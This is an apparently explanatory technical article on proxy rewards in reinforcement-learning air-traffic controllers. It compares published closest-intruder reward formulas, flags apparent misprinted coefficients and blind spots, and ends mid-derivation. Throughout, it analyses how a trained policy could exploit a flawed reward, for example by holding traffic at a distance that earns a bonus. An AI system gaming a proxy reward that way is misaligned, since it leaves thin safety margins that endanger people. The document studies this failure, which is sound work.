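# Proxy reward failure in learned air-traffic controllers: distance to the nearest aircraft and real safety

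## Keeping aircraft apart, and training a machine to do it

Each air traffic controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector, and directs aircraft through it while keeping them at least a set distance apart. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained computer programs to do part of this work in simulation. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. In many of these projects, the safety part of the score depends on the distance to the nearest other aircraft. A short distance often means danger, but distance doesn't fully measure danger, so a program that learns to score well on it may still leave thin safety margins.

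### The controller's task and its margins

A controller follows aircraft on a radar display, which in the UK refreshes every six seconds, and instructs pilots by radio to turn, climb, descend or change speed. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four parts. The controller has to get each aircraft to the right exit point, get it to the height agreed with the next sector, keep it clear of other traffic, and do all this with few instructions, because each one takes up the pilot's attention and time on a shared radio frequency. These aims compete, since long detours would keep aircraft far apart but serve the other aims poorly.

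The separation minimum is the distance that must remain between two aircraft. Under radar, it is typically 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) horizontally in en-route airspace and 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) nearer to airports, or 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft need to meet only the horizontal or the vertical minimum, so one jet may cross directly above another. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both minimums at once.

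A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. To find one, a controller or a program projects the current paths forward to the closest point of approach, the moment when the two aircraft will be nearest, and checks how far apart they will be then. How soon that moment comes depends on the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. Usage varies. *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (Brittain and Wei, 2019) counts a "conflict" whenever two aircraft are actually less than 3 nautical miles apart, which is a loss of separation as defined here.

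Separation minima are much larger than the distances at which aircraft are likely to hit each other. Safety engineers commonly define a near mid-air collision (NMAC) as two aircraft passing within about 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The smaller horizontal minimum, three nautical miles (about 18,200 feet), is roughly 36 times the horizontal NMAC threshold, and the larger is roughly 61 times. The extra distance is meant to give people time to notice and correct a mistake.

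If separation fails, collision avoidance is the remaining layer of protection. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes separation assurance, which is the controller's job, from collision avoidance, which warns pilots or recommends a manoeuvre when aircraft are getting too close. Airliners use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for collision avoidance. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend when a collision looks possible within roughly 15 to 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. TCAS is not a substitute for separation because it acts late and cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Engineers grade collision avoidance systems by the risk ratio,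 which is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine in ten NMACs.

### Reinforcement learning, followed through one aircraft

Brittain and Wei trained their controller in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. One of their two scenarios has three routes that meet at two intersections, and 30 Boeing 747-400s that enter at random intervals. Aircraft must stay on their routes, so the controller can keep them apart only by speeding them up or slowing them down.

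From the point of view of any one aircraft, called the ownship, every other aircraft is an intruder. Every 12 seconds of simulated time, the program receives an observation, a list of numbers that includes the ownship's speed, its acceleration, and its distances to the intersection and to the end of its route. The list also includes the same information for the three closest intruders, along with the distance to each. Intruders on a crossing route are dropped from the list once they reach the intersection. The program uses these numbers to choose one of three speed instructions: the minimum cruising speed, the current speed or the maximum cruising speed. BlueSky then moves all the traffic forward by 12 seconds and computes a reward. The reward is a penalty if the nearest aircraft is within 3 nautical miles, a smaller penalty if it is within 10, and zero otherwise.

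The policy is the learned rule that maps an observation to an instruction. Here it is a neural network, and every aircraft uses a copy of the same network.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over the whole flight, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

How much the discount factor γ reduces a future penalty depends on the length of each simulator step. Brittain and Wei set γ to 0.99. In their simulator, a penalty ten simulated minutes ahead is 50 steps away, so it counts at 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61% of its full size. Carvell and colleagues also use 0.99, but their simulator advances in six-second steps, so the same ten minutes take 100 steps and the penalty counts at about 37%.

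At the start the network chooses speeds more or less at random. After each batch of experience, the learning algorithm compares the return that followed each choice with a separate prediction of that return, and makes choices that beat the prediction more likely. Brittain and Wei trained the network on 20,000 episodes of the scenario with intersections, which took less than four days of computing, and then tested the finished policy on 200 more. On average, 29.99 of the 30 aircraft left the sector without a loss of separation, with a standard deviation of 0.141. These figures are consistent with one pair of aircraft coming too close in one of the 200 episodes. They measure success against the 3-mile minimum and do not provide an NMAC count or a risk ratio.

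Throughout training, the reward is the network's only information about what its designers want. The network has no concept of an aircraft or of why two should not collide. If the designers care about something that does not affect the reward, training will not adjust the policy to account for it.

### Why designers use a stand-in

The true objective is what designers want from a controller: a low risk of collision and orderly, efficient traffic. The proxy reward is the quantity the system is trained to maximise instead.

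Rewarding the true objective directly, with a penalty for each collision and nothing else, fails because collisions are too rare to learn from. Even near collisions are rare, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that two aircraft cross at the same height and that every miss distance from zero to 5 nautical miles is equally likely, a simplification far harsher than real traffic. About one crossing in 61 brings them within 500 feet. In the other 60, a learner penalised only for NMACs scores zero whether it flew carefully or was lucky. Informative cases become rarer still as the policy improves. Three crossings in five come within 3 nautical miles and all come within 10, so a penalty that begins at 10 nautical miles gives the learner a signal in every encounter.

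A reward is sparse if it arrives only at rare events and dense if it arrives at most steps. Reward shaping, which is standard in this field, adds intermediate rewards or penalties to speed up learning. *BlueSky-Gym*, by Groot, Leto and colleagues, provides seven ready-made training environments built on BlueSky. In four of them the aircraft must avoid other traffic, and all four combine dense and sparse rewards.

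A designer might penalise only actual losses of separation, which are more common than collisions and have an official definition. Carvell and colleagues criticise an earlier system for this. They argue that real control is fail-safe, meaning that aircraft should be on paths that preserve the 5-mile minimum even if the controller issues no further instruction. A reward that penalises only actual losses allows a policy to leave two aircraft heading towards each other and turn one away late. In simulation, the policy receives no penalty if the turn works, but with a blocked radio frequency or a slow pilot the same manoeuvre could end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). This argument rests on the form of the reward rather than on observed accidents, and it does not establish how often trained policies behave this way.

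A measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines optimise it. This is an informal version of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy targets in the 1970s. Distance and safety go together in ordinary traffic partly because controllers also attend to other things, such as each aircraft's heading and speed. A learning algorithm has no such habits and searches for any behaviour that raises the return, so it can reach situations where the usual link between distance and safety is weak.

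Brittain and Wei state that maximising the total reward solves the problem if the reward reflects the goal. According to Goodhart's law, a reward that reflects the goal only roughly tends to become a worse guide to it as it is optimised. This is a rule of thumb, and some proxies remain reliable even under heavy optimisation. Whether distance to the nearest aircraft is one of them depends on the exact formula and on the traffic.

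### Who builds learned controllers, and whether any of them handles live traffic

Much of the work comes from universities. Brittain and Wei, then at Iowa State University, describe themselves as the first group to study autonomous air traffic control with deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many aircraft learn at once. They say they were inspired by NASA, where Heinz Erzberger and colleagues had built the Autoresolver, a non-learning program that computes candidate flight paths one after another until one meets all its conditions. Many groups use a simulator from TU Delft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research centre, developed the decision logic of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, and has also worked on simulation tools for learned separation.

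The main British effort is Project Bluebird, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the country's leading provider of air traffic services. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, the project involves more than 40 experts and aims to develop agents that could in future help, and potentially advise, human controllers.

Most published systems cover a small part of a controller's job. Carvell and colleagues note that much of the literature leaves out climbs and descents, and that Brittain and Wei's aircraft all fly at one level and change only their speed. Groot and colleagues add that research groups have often built their own simulators and scenarios and kept the code private, which makes it hard to compare results.

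The American and British evidence from 2026 on live traffic supports the same conclusion. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of an AI-supported tool named SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that SMART combines about 200 data streams to forecast congestion hours or days ahead, that it does not control aircraft, and that FAA staff must review its recommendations. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer and leaves responsibility for separation with controllers. The week before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had said that AI would at first provide controllers with information, as Ryan reported in *Duffy* (2026). In April, Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, had said more bluntly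 that "humans will separate airplanes," according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

British controllers already use software that predicts where aircraft will go and lets them test an instruction before they give it. Carvell and colleagues note that these tools do not suggest which instruction to issue, and that the controller is entirely responsible for the decision and its safety. Bluebird's agents select and carry out instructions themselves, with some scope for human override, but they do so inside a digital twin, a simulation of UK airspace built from operational data. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) say the twin is currently used for training and development. In January 2026 they still listed a live shadow trial among the project's aims. Aerospace America, the magazine of the American aeronautics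 institute, describes a planned 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time information about aircraft positions and trajectories, which is still far short of instructing pilots.

The project has also adapted the course that NATS gives to trainee controllers, so that people can judge the agents. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes this approach, which rests on the argument that good controlling is hard to translate into numbers. The agents failed their first set of trials. In an account published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, the team attributed the failure to processing power, not to the agents' method. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), live deployment would still require substantial technical validation and regulatory work.

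None of these sources describes a learned controller that issues separation instructions to live traffic. They cover only two countries, so there could be a trial elsewhere, though such a system would differ sharply from what both national providers describe. For now, evidence about how learned controllers behave comes from simulators, and much of the argument that a distance reward can mislead them is based on analysis of the published formulas, not on incidents in the air.

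## How closest-intruder rewards are written

A closest-intruder reward is usually a formula with three cases. An aircraft receives a large penalty when its nearest intruder is inside a threshold distance, a smaller penalty that shrinks with distance between that threshold and an outer limit, and no penalty beyond the limit. The first formula compared here is the one Brittain and Wei used in 2019. Brittain, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, later adapted it for air taxis, and Wei, at George Washington University, co-wrote a 2026 version in which distance matters less. Scores calculated from the printed coefficients show which positions score best under each formula, but not how any trained policy behaved.

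### The 2019 formula

Brittain and Wei borrowed their general approach from work by Everett, Chen and How on ground robots that avoid bumping into each other. They gave each aircraft a radius of 1.5 nautical miles, half of their separation minimum, so that two aircraft "touch" at the moment they lose separation. At every step, each aircraft receives a reward that depends on d, the distance in nautical miles to the nearest other aircraft:

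reward = −1, if d is less than 3

reward = −0.1 + 0.005d, if d is at least 3 but less than 10

reward = 0, if d is 10 or more

An aircraft scores −0.05 when its nearest neighbour is just inside 10 miles, −0.075 at 5 miles and −0.085 at 3 miles. Below 3 miles the score is −1 at every distance, so a gap of 2.9 miles scores the same as a gap of 500 feet.

The two jumps matter more than the slope between them. Crossing the 10-mile line lowers the reward by 0.05, closing from 10 miles to 3 lowers it by only another 0.035, and crossing the 3-mile line lowers it by a further 0.915. Training on this formula therefore gives a policy a strong incentive to keep other aircraft outside 3 miles, a weaker one to keep them outside 10, and almost none to prefer 8 miles to 4. An aircraft scores −0.06 at 8 miles and −0.08 at 4, even though 4 miles would be a loss of separation in most en-route airspace, where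 the usual minimum is 5.

The formula has no term for delay, although Brittain and Wei list minimising delay among their simulation's objectives. An aircraft flying at any speed gets the best possible return, zero, if no other aircraft ever comes within 10 miles of it. Leaving out delay had limited consequences in this simulation because the jets could not fly below their minimum cruising speed and so kept moving towards the exit.

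Brittain and Wei also do not say whether the reward, like the network's observation, ignores crossing traffic that has reached the intersection. If the reward counts that traffic, an aircraft can lose points because of a neighbour that is missing from its observation.

### Versions with more manoeuvres and smaller distances

*A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) introduced a successor, D2MAV-A, whose network accepts any number of intruders. The paper's August 2020 version keeps the three cases and adds a penalty of 0.001 for each manoeuvre. At the 2019 slope of 0.005 per nautical mile, this penalty equals the reward for 0.2 nautical miles of extra distance for one step, so an instruction that gains more distance than that immediately outweighs the penalty. But the slope printed for D2MAV-A is 0.05, ten times the original.

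Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *AAM-Gym*, rewrote the formula for advanced air mobility, the planned use of small, often electric aircraft as air taxis and cargo carriers. AAM-Gym is a software testbed whose first test case has 100 aircraft flying helicopter routes over New York. The penalty of 1 applies below 150 metres, the paper's NMAC distance. Between 150 and 3,000 metres the reward is −1 + 0.0003d, with d in metres.

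Compared with the 2019 formula, this one gives the learner a much clearer signal from each change in distance and a much fainter one from the NMAC threshold. An aircraft scores −0.1 when the closest intruder is just inside 3,000 metres, −0.55 at 1,500 metres and −0.955 at 150 metres. Crossing into an NMAC lowers the score by only another 0.045, the same as closing from 300 metres to 150. The paper describes the two coefficients as small constants, but the constant of 1 is as large as the NMAC penalty.

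AAM-Gym's aircraft can also hover, with speeds from 0 to 150 knots. Under the 2019 formula, an aircraft that stopped in empty airspace would avoid every penalty without ever arriving. Brittain and colleagues therefore subtract 0.001 at every step to discourage airborne holding, and another 0.001 for any instruction except to hold the current speed. Both penalties are much smaller than the distance term. A hundred steps of waiting in empty airspace add up to a penalty of 0.1, the same as one step with a neighbour just inside 3,000 metres. Being 3.3 metres farther from the closest intruder for one step offsets the penalty for a speed change, so that penalty matters most when no intruder is in range.

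*Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) describes SACD-A, a Lincoln Laboratory system that added climbs and descents to the available instructions. It uses the New York route network with lanes stacked at 400, 700, 1,000, 1,300 and 1,600 feet, and it issues an instruction every four seconds. The reward subtracts 0.001 for a speed change, 0.01 for an altitude change and a further 0.001 for each step.

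Because these aircraft can choose to pass over one another, the penalty of 1 now applies only when the distance is below 500 feet and the height difference is below 100 feet, the common NMAC thresholds. From 500 to 3,280 feet, the reward is −0.1 + 0.0001d.

### Aziz and Wei's mixed formula

Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, used distance to the nearest aircraft as one of several reward terms. Their aircraft, which can also hover, receive a speed instruction every second. The reward depends on whether the program predicts a loss of separation within a fixed look-ahead time, L.

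If it predicts none, the aircraft earns a positive reward for flying close to its desired speed:

speed reward = αᵥ × (1 − speed deviation ÷ speed range)

Here αᵥ is a weight that the designers choose. An aircraft at exactly its desired speed earns the whole weight.

If the program does predict a loss of separation, the speed reward disappears and the aircraft receives a penalty based on T, the time remaining until separation fails:

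conflict penalty = −α꜀ × (L − T) ÷ L

When only a quarter of the look-ahead time remains, the penalty is 75% of its weight, α꜀.

Distance to the nearest intruder enters once separation has actually failed, which by default means inside 5 nautical miles. This adds a further penalty with its own weight, αₗ:

distance penalty = −αₗ × (5 nautical miles − d) ÷ (5 nautical miles − 500 feet)

The fraction rises from zero at 5 miles to about 41% at 3 miles, 81% at 1 mile and 100% at 500 feet. Getting closer inside the minimum therefore always makes the score worse, whereas the 2019 formula is flat there. An NMAC brings a large fixed penalty, and the simulator removes the aircraft involved.

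Aziz and Wei give the weight for an NMAC but not the other three weights or the value of L, so a reader cannot work out how much speed the formula trades for a given distance. The training results still allow a rough lower bound on αᵥ. With their discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of perfect speed rewards has a discounted sum of 100αᵥ. The best network's estimated return reached about 83, and speed is the only intended source of positive reward. If the plotted returns use unscaled rewards, αᵥ is at least about 0.83.

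The printed terms compare as follows, with all rewards given per step.

| System | Threshold for the largest penalty | Distance term outside that threshold | Outer limit | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittain and Wei, 2019 | −1 below 3 nautical miles | −0.1 + 0.005d, d in nautical miles | 10 nautical miles | None |
| D2MAV-A, 2020 | −1 below 3 nautical miles | −0.1 + 0.05d | 10 nautical miles | −0.001 for a manoeuvre |
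| AAM-Gym, 2022 | −1 below 150 metres | −1 + 0.0003d, d in metres | 3,000 metres | −0.001 for a speed change; −0.001 every step |
| SACD-A, 2023 | −1 below 500 feet, with a height difference below 100 feet | −0.1 + 0.0001d, unit of d not given | 3,280 feet | −0.001 for a speed change; −0.01 for an altitude change; −0.001 every step |
| Aziz and Wei, 2026 | NMAC within 500 feet, weight printed as −100 | Rises from zero at 5 nautical miles to full weight at 500 feet; weight not given | 5 nautical miles | Speed reward and time-based conflict penalty; weights not given |

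### Coefficients that turn a penalty into a bonus

Some of these printed numbers do not produce the penalties the papers describe. With D2MAV-A's slope of 0.05 per mile, the distance term is −0.1 + 0.15 = +0.05 at 3 miles and rises to about +0.40 just under 10 miles. An aircraft with no others nearby scores zero, so the formula as printed gives a higher reward for keeping another aircraft about 9.9 miles away. The penalty of 1 for a loss of separation still applies.

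The simplest explanation is a missing zero, since the coefficient was 0.005 a year earlier. The program may instead have measured distance as a fraction of the 10-mile limit. The term would then be 0.05 × (d ÷ 10), or 0.005d, which makes the reward identical to the 2019 one.

The unit of distance in SACD-A's formula is unclear. The formula makes good sense if d is in metres. Its outer limit of 3,280 feet is 1,000 metres, and a coefficient of 0.0001 per metre brings the penalty to zero at that distance. At 500 feet, or 152 metres, the score would be about −0.085, the same as the 2019 score at the edge of the 3-mile circle. But the paper's list of settings gives the distance limits in feet. If d is in feet as well, an aircraft scores −0.05 at 500 feet, zero at 1,000 feet and about +0.23 just under 3,280 feet, so the intended penalty is a bonus over 82% of the range in which it applies.

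As one intruder approaches from far away, the score goes from zero to −1 in every version, but the way it changes in between differs greatly.

| Formula | Change on crossing the outer limit | Change between the outer limit and the threshold | Change on crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittain and Wei, 2019 | −0.05 | −0.035 | −0.915 |
| AAM-Gym | −0.10 | −0.855 | −0.045 |
| SACD-A, d in metres | 0 | −0.085 | −0.915 |
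| SACD-A, d in feet | +0.23 | −0.28 | −0.95 |
| D2MAV-A as printed | +0.40 | −0.35 | −1.05 |

All the formulas still penalise an approach once the intruder is inside the outer limit. But the reversed versions reward having another aircraft at a moderate distance more than having none nearby, so a policy trained on them would gain at every step by staying at that distance from other traffic.

Aziz and Wei's term for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) also has a sign problem. They define it as minus a weight and then set the weight to −100, which taken literally gives an aircraft +100 for an NMAC. Their text calls the term a large penalty, and in this case the test results fairly convincingly rule out the literal reading. Training with a bonus of 100 would have pushed policies towards NMACs, but the single-layer network averaged 0.002 per test episode.

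### Aircraft directly above one another

SACD-A's three cases also leave a gap, whichever unit d is in. Suppose one air taxi is in the 700-foot lane and another is directly above it in the 1,000-foot lane. Brittain and colleagues define distance in SACD-A as the straight line between two aircraft, so d is 300 feet.

The penalty of 1 does not apply, because the height difference is more than 100 feet. The sloping penalty does not apply either, because it starts at a distance of 500 feet. The lower aircraft therefore falls under the final case, "otherwise", and receives a reward of zero, the same as if no other aircraft were present.

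If the upper aircraft moves 1,000 feet to one side, the straight-line distance grows to about 1,044 feet (318 metres) and the sloping penalty takes effect. With d in metres, the score is −0.068, which is worse than before even though the aircraft are more than three times as far apart. The score drops from zero to about −0.085 at a sideways offset of 400 feet, where the straight-line distance reaches 500 feet. A policy that maximised the printed reward would tend to keep its aircraft within that 400 feet, almost directly under its neighbour.

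Stacking is acceptable because the lanes exist so that aircraft can pass above one another. Even with the simulator's random altitude error of up to 100 feet per aircraft, aircraft in neighbouring lanes start at least 100 feet apart. A designer could therefore reasonably decide that vertical separation excuses horizontal closeness, but then the sloping penalty should also disappear whenever two aircraft are in different lanes. In the printed formula it does not. An aircraft directly overhead but two lanes up, 600 feet away, gives a score of −0.082, while one in the adjacent lane gives zero.

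If d meant horizontal distance instead, any aircraft directly overhead would score zero regardless of the lane. The sideways penalty would remain.

The printed height condition, which requires the relative altitude to be below 100 feet, is also missing an absolute value. In AAM-Gym, relative altitude is the intruder's height minus the ownship's, so an intruder in the lane below has a relative altitude of −300 feet and meets the condition. If SACD-A uses the same convention, the upper aircraft in the stacked pair receives the full penalty of 1 and the lower one receives none, even though the vertical distance is the same for both.

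Adding the absolute value would fix this asymmetry but leave the penalty-free zone overhead. To close that gap, the designers could extend the sloping penalty to every position inside the outer limit that is not an NMAC, or waive it whenever the height difference is at least 100 feet. It is unclear from the description of the reward which they intended.

### Misprints or working settings

The bonuses for nearby traffic appear to be misprints, because they contradict the papers' own descriptions. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* calls the distance term a penalty, and Brittain and colleagues say that the coefficients in SACD-A penalise aircraft as they approach the threshold.

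The SACD-A coefficients were the same when Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden presented the work at the 2024 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The 2024 paper adds that the team tuned each parameter separately by hand. This makes a reversed penalty in the running program less likely, since the team would have had a good chance of noticing the effect of changing the distance coefficient alone. The paper also contains another mismatch between text and table. Its text says the policy preferred climbing, but its table shows that 2.8% of chosen actions were descents and 0.7% were climbs.

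Other groups' descriptions of their rewards also disagree with their formulas. Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone to avoid one other drone by changing heading. They write in their summary that the reward encourages safety through the closest lateral distance. The formula they print has terms for energy use, progress towards the destination and a conflict left unresolved one minute before collision, but it does not include the distance between the drones.

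Good test results are limited evidence of a misprint. On average, D2MAV-A brought between 29.99 and 30 of 30 aircraft through without a loss of separation, but that measure counts only breaches of the 3-mile minimum, which the printed formula still penalises heavily. Under the reversed penalty, a policy that held a neighbour at 9 miles to collect the bonus would pass the same test. SACD-A's low NMAC rates are also inconclusive, because two aircraft between 1,000 and 3,280 feet apart are not in an NMAC under either reading of the unit.

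SACD-A's choice of actions is slight further evidence that d is in metres. If d were in feet, flying alongside another aircraft could bring a reward of up to 0.23 per step, more than 200 times the per-step penalty for taking longer, so slowing down to prolong the encounter would often increase the total reward. In the tests, though, speed-up instructions made up 5% of all actions and slow-down instructions only 0.5%. However, an aircraft might also speed up to stay beside a faster neighbour.

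Readers can check the D2MAV-A reward in the training code and in the journal version, which Brittain, Yang and Wei published in the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems* in 2021. In their 2019 paper, Brittain and Wei said they would put their code on GitHub. The free zone in SACD-A is harder to resolve from publications, because the 2023 and 2024 papers print the same cases. Only the program that computed the rewards would show whether an aircraft directly overhead was really scored as if no aircraft were there.

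## What distance to the nearest aircraft does not measure

Even with every coefficient printed correctly, a closest-intruder reward scores a traffic situation by a single distance, so situations that share that distance get the same score, however much they differ in danger. Brittain and Wei's 2019 formula and simple geometry are enough to calculate how large these differences can be, but not how often a trained controller gets into such situations.

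### Closing speed and miss distance

The 2019 formula gives an aircraft the same score, −0.0845, in two different situations. In the first, one jet follows another along the same route, 3.1 nautical miles behind, at the same height and speed. The gap stays at 3.1 miles until one of them changes speed. In the second, two jets are 3.1 miles apart and flying straight at each other at 450 knots each. They are closing at 900 knots, a quarter of a nautical mile per second, and will meet in 12.4 seconds.

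Twelve seconds is very little time to avoid a collision. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, allows a pilot five seconds to respond to an instruction, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). That would leave 7.4 of the 12.4 seconds. Even if one jet then instantly began descending at 1,500 feet per minute, a rate that TCAS can call for, it would be only 185 feet lower when the two met.

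TCAS would normally have intervened much earlier. At cruising altitude, it tells pilots to climb or descend when the closest approach is about 35 seconds away. Two jets closing at 900 knots are then 8.75 nautical miles apart, and the 2019 formula gives each a score of −0.056. Two jets flying side by side at that distance get the same score, even though they are not converging.

A head-on encounter is an extreme case. Brittain and Wei's aircraft stay on routes that cross or merge, so their more dangerous encounters are crossings. Two jets flying at 450 knots on a collision course at right angles approach each other at 636 knots, so when they are 3.1 miles apart they are 17.5 seconds from colliding.

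How soon two aircraft will be nearest is only half of the forecast, because they may still pass far apart. Cuppen, in *Conflict Prioritization with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formulas for the closest point of approach. If **d** is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and **v** is its relative velocity, and neither aircraft turns or changes speed:

time to closest approach = −(**d** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

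miss distance = √(|**d**|² − time² × |**v**|²)

The dot product **d** · **v** is negative while the aircraft are getting closer, so the time is positive.

Two jets 8 miles apart with a relative speed of 900 knots would collide in 32 seconds if they were flying straight at each other. If they were flying in opposite directions along parallel tracks 6 miles apart, they would pass safely in 21 seconds. An aircraft scores −0.06 in both cases. Time to closest approach alone would make the safe pair look more dangerous, because they reach their closest point sooner. As Katz and colleagues explain, TCAS projects the two paths forward at constant velocity and issues an alert if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both below their thresholds.

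*A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* notes that the closest neighbours do not always have the strongest influence, because speed and direction matter too. In its example, an ownship and two aircraft on a crossing route are approaching an intersection. The nearer aircraft will be through before the ownship arrives, but the farther one will get there at a more similar time, so it matters more. The paper's system, D2MAV-A (the 2020 successor to Brittain and Wei's system), therefore uses a network that learns how much weight to give each intruder. The safety term in its reward still depends only on the distance to the nearest one.

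In simulated traffic, the risk from a nearby aircraft depended on its direction as well as its distance. Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011), in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, generated ten million pairs of flight paths from a statistical model of US radar data. The model represents aircraft flying under visual rules without instructions from a controller, and no simulated aircraft took avoiding action. They recorded how often an intruder that passed through a given position relative to the other aircraft went on to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The probability of an NMAC was 10% for an intruder at the same height and 4,000 feet directly ahead. It was 5% for an intruder about 8,000 feet ahead, and also for one only about 3,000 feet behind.

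These distances are well below the 3-mile minimum, but they fall within the range of AAM-Gym's air-taxi formula. Under that formula, an intruder 8,000 feet ahead gives a score of −0.27 and one 3,000 feet behind gives −0.73, although the simulated risk is the same. A policy trained on this formula would have more reason to move away from the aircraft behind. The comparison is rough because Weibel and his co-authors simulated ordinary aircraft at 7,500 feet and had few overtaking encounters.

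### Several aircraft at once

An ownship with one intruder at 3.1 miles scores −0.0845. If four more aircraft arrive at 3.2 miles, the score does not change because the shortest distance is still 3.1 miles.

The danger does change, because each neighbour rules out some of the ownship's manoeuvres. Engineers describe this with a collision cone, which Cuppen uses as the basis for choosing avoidance manoeuvres. The cone contains every direction of relative movement that would lead to a loss of separation. If the intruder is at distance D and the separation minimum is R, the cone extends to each side of the line between the two aircraft by an angle of

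arcsin(R ÷ D)

With a 3-mile minimum, the cone's half-angle is 75 degrees for an intruder at 3.1 miles. The cone covers 151 of the 360 degrees in which the ownship could move relative to the intruder, and leaves 209 free. For an intruder at 3.2 miles, the cone covers 139 degrees.

If all five neighbours are spaced evenly around the ownship, and all six aircraft fly at the same height, speed and heading, the neighbours are at least 3.7 miles from one another and no aircraft has lost separation. But the five cones overlap all the way round. If the others hold their course, any lasting change of speed or heading by the ownship will bring it within 3 miles of one of them. It can escape only by climbing or descending, which Brittain and Wei's aircraft cannot do. If storms ahead forced the ownship to turn, it would have no room to do so, although it would have had plenty with only one neighbour.

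Aircraft that can change only their speed run out of options with fewer neighbours. If one aircraft is 3.1 miles ahead on the same route and another is 3.2 miles behind, the aircraft between them can neither speed up nor slow down for long.

Cuppen's experiments show that crowding affects safety in ways that a count of neighbours would not capture. The experiments started from a geometric program that looks for a velocity outside every intruder's cone of conflicting velocities, and added a learned policy that chose which intruders the program should consider. In the 20 training scenarios, each with 11 aircraft, the policy reduced losses of separation from 46 to 12, while conflicts rose slightly from 744 to 789. In one illustration, avoiding three intruders together required a turn of almost 180 degrees, which led to a loss of separation. When the program left out one intruder, the ownship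 flew straight on and that intruder moved out of the way. A penalty summed over all neighbours would reflect the extra aircraft without showing which of them block the ownship's escape routes.

### Height and position error

Horizontal distance is enough to detect a loss of separation when all aircraft fly at one level, as in Brittain and Wei's simulation, but not in layered airspace. Under the 2019 formula, an aircraft with a neighbour 2.9 miles away scores −1 whether the neighbour is at the same height or 1,000 feet higher, although only the pair at the same height has lost separation.

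Using the straight-line distance hardly helps, because 1,000 feet of vertical separation is only 0.16 nautical miles and lengthens a 2.9-mile horizontal gap to just 2.905 miles. Straight-line distance gives a foot the same weight in every direction, but the separation minimum is much smaller vertically than horizontally. Weibel and colleagues found a similar difference in risk. The region with an NMAC probability of at least 5% extended about 8,000 feet ahead of the aircraft but only about 200 feet above it.

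SACD-A, the air-taxi system with stacked lanes, uses the straight-line distance. If its formula takes distances in metres, an aircraft scores −0.073 whether an intruder is 900 feet ahead in the same lane or 900 feet directly overhead, three lanes up. In the simulation by Weibel and colleagues, the risk is above 10% for the intruder ahead and below 5% for the one overhead. Vertical speed also matters. An intruder 1,000 feet above in level flight may stay there for an hour, while one descending at 2,000 feet per minute will reach the ownship's height in 30 seconds.

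All these examples assume that the aircraft's positions are known exactly. That is true in a simulator, but real equipment reports positions with some error. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues report in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the altitude-reporting standard behind TCAS requires a reading to be within 125 feet of the true value 95% of the time. That tolerance is larger than the 100-foot vertical threshold for an NMAC. If two aircraft only just meet the standard, their errors are independent and normally distributed, and their reported heights differ by 200 feet, there is about a 13% chance that the real difference is less than 100 feet. With perfect instruments, the same reported distance would carry no such risk.

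Horizontal positions also go out of date. A British radar display refreshes every six seconds, and in that time two jets closing at 900 knots get 1.5 miles closer. A gap displayed as 3.1 miles may be only 1.6 miles just before the next refresh.

Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS works from a single best estimate of each aircraft's position and movement. They explain that its successor, ACAS X, accounts for uncertainty by using a set of possible states, each weighted by its probability, and performs better as a result. The published closest-intruder formulas use a single distance.

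### Breaches between two checks

Brittain and Wei's program calculates the reward every 12 seconds. Two jets closing at 900 knots move 3 miles relative to each other in that time, so one can enter and leave the other's 3-mile circle without the program recording it.

To see which breaches can go unrecorded, treat the ownship as stationary at the centre of a circle with a radius of 3 miles. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the intruder's path relative to the ownship is a straight line. Let m be the miss distance, the length of the perpendicular from the centre to that line. The part of the line inside the circle is a chord, and by Pythagoras its length is

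chord = 2√(3² − m²)

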